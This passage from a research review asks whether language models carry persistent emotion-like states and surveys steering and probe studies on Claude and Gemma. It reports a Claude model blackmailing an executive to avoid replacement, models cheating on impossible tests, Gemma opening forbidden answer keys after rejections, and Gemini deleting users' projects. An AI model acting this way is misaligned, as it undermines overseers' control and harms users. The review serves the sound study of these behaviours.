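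a(t) = a(t−1) + k × (e(t) − a(t−1))

where a is the stored value, e is the emotional tone of the latest turn, and k sets how quickly a follows it. The agents' emotional tone persisted after hostile messages and then recovered. A version that worked out its tone afresh at each turn did neither. This is a leaky integrator attached to a language model, so it is open to the same objection as the Bergen fish: the designers put the state in.

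### Emotion concepts inside Claude

The most detailed search for states that nobody designed comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity on the stories and calculated an "emotion vector" for each emotion:

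v = average activity for that emotion − average activity across all the emotions

Researchers can use such a vector to measure how strongly the model represents an emotion at a given word. They can also add the vector to the model's activity, which they call steering. At a steering strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5 percent as large as the model's typical activity.

The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and kept the rest of the message the same, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers.

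To test whether the vectors affect behavior, the researchers had the model play an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 percent, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

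Steering also affected cheating on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent as the strength of the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to +0.1. In one example, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its writing, so the vector did more than change the model's tone. The same vector also made the model harsher toward users.

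A single scale from good to bad mood can't explain these effects, because the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. Weak steering toward anger increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which cost it its leverage. The *SF1* neurons in section 5 similarly produced different behavior at different levels of activity.

These experiments resemble the one in which Allen and colleagues activated thirst neurons in sated mice. But the researchers steered the model throughout the blackmail scenario, which is like leaving on the light that activates the neurons. The results therefore can't show whether desperation would have continued after the steering stopped.

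### Does the emotion last, or does the model recall it?

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as "locally scoped". They mostly reflect the emotion that matters for the next few words, not a lasting condition of the character who is speaking. When a story mentions a calm friend, the "calm" vector becomes active again when the story later refers to her.

Earlier context can still have an effect. In another test, a user says that a marriage has been going really well or has been really hard, then describes an anniversary party in the same words either way. The model's later layers represented less happiness after "hard". A small difference continued through the description of the party and became much larger just before the model began its reply. This is a kind of persistence, but the reply was going to be about the couple, so their troubles were still relevant.

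The researchers also looked directly for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on dialogues in which speakers expressed, hid or didn't mention an emotion. When the emotion was unmentioned and the topic neutral, the probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39 percent of cases, against about 7 percent by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of its training dialogues.

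They conclude that Claude may recall an emotion from the earlier text whenever it becomes relevant, much like the latch made of attention in section 8. They also doubt that we should expect persistent activity in a network that can access its past. This is a good reason not to require the mechanism that brains use. The mark of persistence concerns how an earlier threat affects later processing, and a state that the model recalls at every step could meet it. But the recalled threat would have to affect the model even when it was irrelevant to the current task.

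*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) reports something similar in smaller models. The study trained probes to identify the emotion of a user's message from a model's activity while it wrote its reply. The probes could still detect the emotion hundreds of tokens into the reply, and anger and fear remained detectable longest. But the user's message was still in the text, and a model has to keep track of a person's fear to comfort them, so the probes may have detected what the reply was about rather than a lasting state of the model.

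The best evidence that one of Claude's emotions ends when a goal is met comes from a single programming transcript. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed and fell when a solution passed the tests. That solution was a cheat that would give wrong answers on other inputs. The dogs in section 2 also stopped at a mere sign of success.

### Spirals of distress

Some models have produced what looks like mounting distress without any steering. In 2025, news outlets reported that Google's Gemini was calling itself a failure and sometimes deleting a user's project. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied this behavior in nine models by giving them tasks, including puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly telling them that their answers were wrong. Another language model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10.

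Gemma 3 27B, the largest model tested from Google's Gemma family, reacted most strongly. Its average score rose from 1.5 on its first reply to 5.5 on its eighth, and more than 70 percent of its eight-turn conversations reached at least 5. For every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, less than 1 percent did. At the extreme, Gemma's replies broke down into capital letters, crying faces and sentence fragments.

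The rising scores resemble the flies' response to repeated shadows, and a leaky integrator could describe both. But the shadows were all alike, while Gemma's input became more discouraging. By the eighth reply, that input included seven rejections and seven of Gemma's own apologies.

Soligo and colleagues nearly eliminated the spirals by briefly training the model to prefer calm replies to frustrated ones. Training on 280 pairs of replies reduced the share of highly frustrated responses from 35 percent to 0.3 percent. But when they gave the retrained model the beginning of a very distressed reply, 38 percent of its continuations were highly frustrated. Distressed text could therefore lead the model to continue a spiral that it would rarely have started.

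That result also suggests a less emotional explanation, that the model continues a breakdown because it has learned to continue text consistently. But the retrained model showed fewer internal signs of negative emotion than the original, even when both processed the same frustrated replies, so the training had changed more than the model's choice of words.

### Does rejection change anything else?

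Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, came closer to testing for a broad state. They compared Gemma 3 27B after its answers were repeatedly rejected and after matched conversations without rejections. After four rejections of its answers to ordinary requests, the model's frustration averaged 4.6 out of 10, compared with 0.3 in the matched conversations.

Both kinds of conversation ended with the same neutral turn, where the frustration in the model's replies fell almost to zero. Its answers to a questionnaire about negative feelings stayed worse. This might be a lingering state, but the model could still read the whole conversation when it answered, so it may have just been describing how the conversation had gone.

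Other measures also disagreed. Probes for frustration responded most to rejected requests, while a probe for desperation responded most when a distressed user described a crisis and nobody rejected anything. Jhaveri and colleagues concluded that they were probably seeing a family of related states rather than a single state. Section 6 described the same problem in animals.

The researchers then gave the model chances to misbehave in 72 new scenarios, for example by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, agreeing with something false, or opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65 percent of the time after seven rejections and 49 percent after seven neutral turns. Almost all the increase came from opening the answer key.

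The probes for frustration and desperation helped predict which replies would break a rule. Each standard-deviation rise in either probe's reading came with about 31 percent higher odds of misbehavior, after accounting for the number of rejections. Frustration visible in the replies did not predict misbehavior.

But two results count against a broad state. Rejection didn't make the model any worse at finding and correcting errors in unrelated arithmetic. Steering Gemma toward desperation slightly reduced misbehavior, by about as much as steering in a random direction did, whereas steering Claude toward desperation had increased it. The steering of Gemma was weak, so this is only modest evidence that desperation played no causal role.

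A model could also open an answer key after seven rejected attempts without being in any special state. The rejections are evidence that honest attempts won't work, so a model aiming only to get the answer should become more likely to look it up.

### Anxiety scores and blissful endings

Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire designed for people. Its scores rose after it read traumatic stories. The scores fell when relaxation exercises followed the stories, but not to their starting level. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a trial of chatbots for depression and anxiety, calls such results metaphorical "state anxiety".

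The caution is reasonable, because a model asked whether it feels tense right after a story about a terrible accident may answer as a person who had just lived through it. The incomplete recovery is not good evidence that the effect persisted either, since the story was still in the text. Testing whether the story had a broader effect would have required measuring something other than answers about anxiety.

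Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 report on the model's behavior, describes a different pattern. When two copies of the model talked to each other without a task, they usually moved from philosophical questions to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual themes. Many of these conversations ended in emoji or near silence.

An agent loop can produce such an ending from a very small tendency. If each reply is 10 percent warmer than the one before, the conversation will be about 17 times as warm after 30 replies, unless something limits it. Neither copy has to carry anything from one reply to the next except the text. The conversations show that a loop can settle into a lasting condition that crowds out other topics. But this condition is a poor match for a state that serves a need, because no danger or shortage starts it and nothing the models achieve ends it.

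### A state, a role, a topic or a goal

All of these results have possible explanations that don't involve a state of the agent. The model might be playing a frightened character. It might be taking the threat into account like any other fact in the text. Or it might be pursuing a goal under pressure while the rest of its processing stays the same.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses the same emotion vectors for itself, the user and characters in stories, which makes role-play hard to rule out. They argue that the model acts by playing the part of an assistant, so a representation that shapes the part also shapes what the model does. This argument is convincing for behavior, but it leaves open whether the assistant's fear changes the model more widely than a fictional character's fear would.

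*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that evidence of an agent's own emotion would have to follow the system's own history and circumstances, not just the emotion concepts in human writing. At least one example from Claude points this way. During a long programming session, its "desperate" vector became more active when it noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Running out of tokens is a problem for a language model but not for most characters in fiction. However, one example can't show how regularly this happens, and the response could still come from human writing, since people in stories often run out of time or money.

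*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) gives the clearest example of the difference between a goal and a state. A cool-headed chess player can keep track of how badly a game is going without feeling bad about it. An agent could likewise detect that its project was in danger, choose the most promising action, and process everything else as before. Williams reviews three prominent studies of emotion-like states in language models, including one by Anthropic, and finds that none tested whether the states bias attention, memory or the interpretation of ambiguous situations, as moods do in people and animals.

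In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that Claude's emotion representations change what it writes but do not narrow its attention, speed up its decisions or shift its motivation. They attribute this partly to the fixed structure of each pass through the network. This structural argument is weak because a rat's wiring is also nearly fixed over a few seconds, yet the strength with which signals pass through it changes. In a transformer, the attention weight given to each word depends on the model's current activity, so an emotion vector could change those weights, though measurements are needed to show whether one does.

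Another study that Williams reviews suggests that one internal direction can affect several kinds of processing. Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to move through a maze where some squares brought a reward and others a penalty. They then added the activity that went with penalties to the model while it did other things. The model became less confident in its answers, repeatedly doubted its reasoning, refused more requests and wrote in a gloomier tone. The same vectors worked on a copy that had never seen the maze, so the training had used something already present in the model.

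This is good evidence of breadth, but the direction seems to represent how well things are going in general, which makes it more like Hebb's general drive than like hunger or fear. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a more specific effect found by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg in 2026. Steering models along a "pain" direction raised their rate of harmful choices from 0–4 percent to 25–75 percent, while steering them equally strongly toward fear had no such effect.

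| Mark | Claude's emotion vectors | Gemma after rejections | Anxiety questionnaires | Two Claudes talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to one need | Partly; emotions differ, but none clearly serves one need | Uncertain; rejection on many kinds of task has this effect | Uncertain; only anxiety measured | No need involved |
| Broad | Yes, under steering | Partly; tone and rule-breaking, but not arithmetic | Not tested | Tone and topic only |
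| Takes priority | Some evidence; desperation overrides the usual restraint | Some evidence; getting an answer overrides a rule | Not tested | Partly; other topics drop out |
| Persists after the trigger | The model seems to recall it from the text | Mostly not; visible frustration ends after a neutral turn | Uncertain; the story stays in the text | Yes, through the text |
| Ends when the need is met | One suggestive transcript | Not tested | Not tested; relaxation is not safety | No |

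### A more decisive test

An experiment could separate these explanations by threatening an agent's task and then measuring its behavior on an unrelated one. One group of agents would read that their project faces cancellation at five o'clock. A second group would read a neutral message of the same length. A third would read the same threat directed at a character in a story they were editing. All three groups would then do the same second task, such as answering questions about a museum's visitor log.

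*Under Pressure* (2026) shows why the identical wording matters. It compares emotional messages sent to a model working on a programming task. The "calm" message asks for the most truthful answer, while the "pressure" message says that a narrow shortcut is acceptable. If the model cheats more after the pressure message, it may just be doing what the message permits.

The visitor log would mix details related to danger, such as a blocked fire exit, with unrelated ones, such as the price of coffee. Researchers could measure the model's attention weights on each kind and which details it later recalls. To measure risk-taking, they could offer the agent a choice between 50 points for certain and an even chance of 120. The agent could also finish the log, ask for help or give up. The project's clock would have to stop throughout, so that hurrying through the log could not help save the project.

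If the threat only affected how the agent pursued its goal, these measures should barely change. If the threat were only a topic, the agent might mention the project but treat the coffee and the gamble as usual. If the agent were role-playing, a threat to the fictional character should have much the same effect as a threat to the agent. If the agent had a state of its own, several measures should change together, and change more when its own project is in danger. Comparing a group whose project is threatened with a group offered a valuable opportunity would show whether the changes are specific to danger.

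To test how the state persists and ends, the researchers would repeat the second task under different conditions. They could tell some agents that the project is safe, and for others delete the threat but keep everything the agent wrote afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents choose the gamble 60 percent of the time after the threat and 40 percent after the neutral message, a difference of 20 points. If the difference is 12 points after the researchers delete the threat and recompute the cache, the agent's own words can sustain more than half of the effect. If it is 16 points when they delete the threat but keep the cached results for the later words, the cache contributes something beyond the words themselves.

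Deleting everything that differs between the groups should eliminate the measured difference, apart from chance. If it doesn't, the researchers have missed something that carries the difference. The more interesting comparison is with an agent that learns the project is safe but can still read the threat. A real defensive state should end in that case.

Researchers have done parts of this. Jhaveri and colleagues used matched neutral conversations, a shared final turn and an unrelated arithmetic task. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) held a question fixed and varied what the model had done just before. A Llama model tended to repeat its earlier behavior, more so for refusing requests and flattering users than for making up facts. This shows carry-over from one turn to the next, but repeating a behavior does not necessarily serve a need. Sofroniew and colleagues compared internal activity on identical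 words after different openings, but those words were still about the same couple as the openings.

None of these studies measured attention, recall and risk-taking together on an unrelated task, or compared a safety signal with deleting the threat. Both experiments would be easier in an open model such as Gemma than in a rat, because researchers can copy the agent at the moment of the threat and run every condition from that same point.
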